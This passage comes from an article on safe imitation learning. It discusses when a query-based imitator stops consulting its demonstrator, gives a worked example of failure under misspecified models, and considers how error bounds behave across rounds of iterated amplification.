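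Even these figures depend on the runs being independent, which Demski doubts. If a training method produces either only safe models or only unsafe ones, and we don't know which, 46,000 runs provide no more assurance than one.

### When no model is correct

The Bayesian guarantee requires a correct model, which Demski considers unrealistic even for imitation. Cohen had argued that an imitator can be bigger than the person it models. Demski replied that the imitator would still have to find that person among an enormous number of possibilities. For example, 100 brain cells with ten relevant settings each have 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. An exact match seems very unlikely, though an imitator may not need that many models, because many different brains might behave almost identically.

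An invented example shows how the query rule can fail when none of the imitator's models is correct. The demonstrator always goes left in winter and right in summer. The imitator has two equally weighted models, and neither allows for the seasons. One gives left a probability of 0.9 all year, and the other gives right a probability of 0.9 all year. The caution threshold α is 0.01.

The imitator starts in winter and queries with probability 0.8. Each answer is "left", which multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by nine. After three answers, the odds are 729 to 1 and the second model leaves the top set. From then on, the imitator never queries. When summer comes, it goes the wrong way 90 per cent of the time, and it can't discover this without queries.

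A smaller α would delay this outcome but not prevent it if the winter were long enough. Occasional random queries, like those in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm for avoiding catastrophe, would help. If the imitator queried at random once in 100 steps, it would probably get its first contrary answer within a few hundred steps of the change. That may be soon enough to correct a wrong turn but not to prevent an irreversible mistake. Ensembles of networks have an advantage here because their uncertainty can rise again when a summer scene looks different, without any new answer from the demonstrator.

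Realizability wouldn't remove the need to keep a demonstrator available either. Demski notes that a wrong program can agree with the correct one for an extremely long time before diverging. No computable function of program length bounds how long this can take. The query bound limits how much the imitator asks but not when, so the last query might come at any time. We therefore can't keep an imitator in a safe training environment until it has finished learning.

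Kosoy hoped to relax the realizability assumption with infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis describes only the parts of the world that are feasible to model with the available computing power. In the 2021 discussion, Kosoy said some details still needed working out.

### Imitation as a route to safe AI

Faithful imitation is attractive for AI safety because a system that copied a person's behaviour would also copy her values, so nobody would have to write them down. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation as probably safe partly for this reason. But the copy has to stay faithful in new situations and over long periods, where agreement between trained networks is least reliable.

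In the 2021 comments, Adam Shimi argued that an imitator can't do much better than its demonstrator, so developers would have a strong incentive to abandon imitation if another method produced more capable systems. One proposed answer is iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person works with many copies of an imitator, a new imitator learns to copy the whole team, and the process repeats. Shimi worried that each round would add its own errors.

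Kosoy thought this was manageable, because repeated rounds are like one longer run and the designer can choose a more cautious threshold. Cohen also expected the bounds to combine across rounds, though they would grow. Suppose we accept a 1 per cent chance of losing the correct model over ten rounds and divide that risk equally among them. If w is the same in each round, α has to be ten times smaller than for a single round, which makes the query bound for each round 1,000 times larger.

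This calculation assumes that a correct model exists in every round. Kosoy pointed out that after enough rounds the team would be too complex for any model to simulate exactly, even if the first demonstrator had not been. Charlie Steiner thought that even a perfect imitation of people would probably not be enough, because people have poor safety properties.
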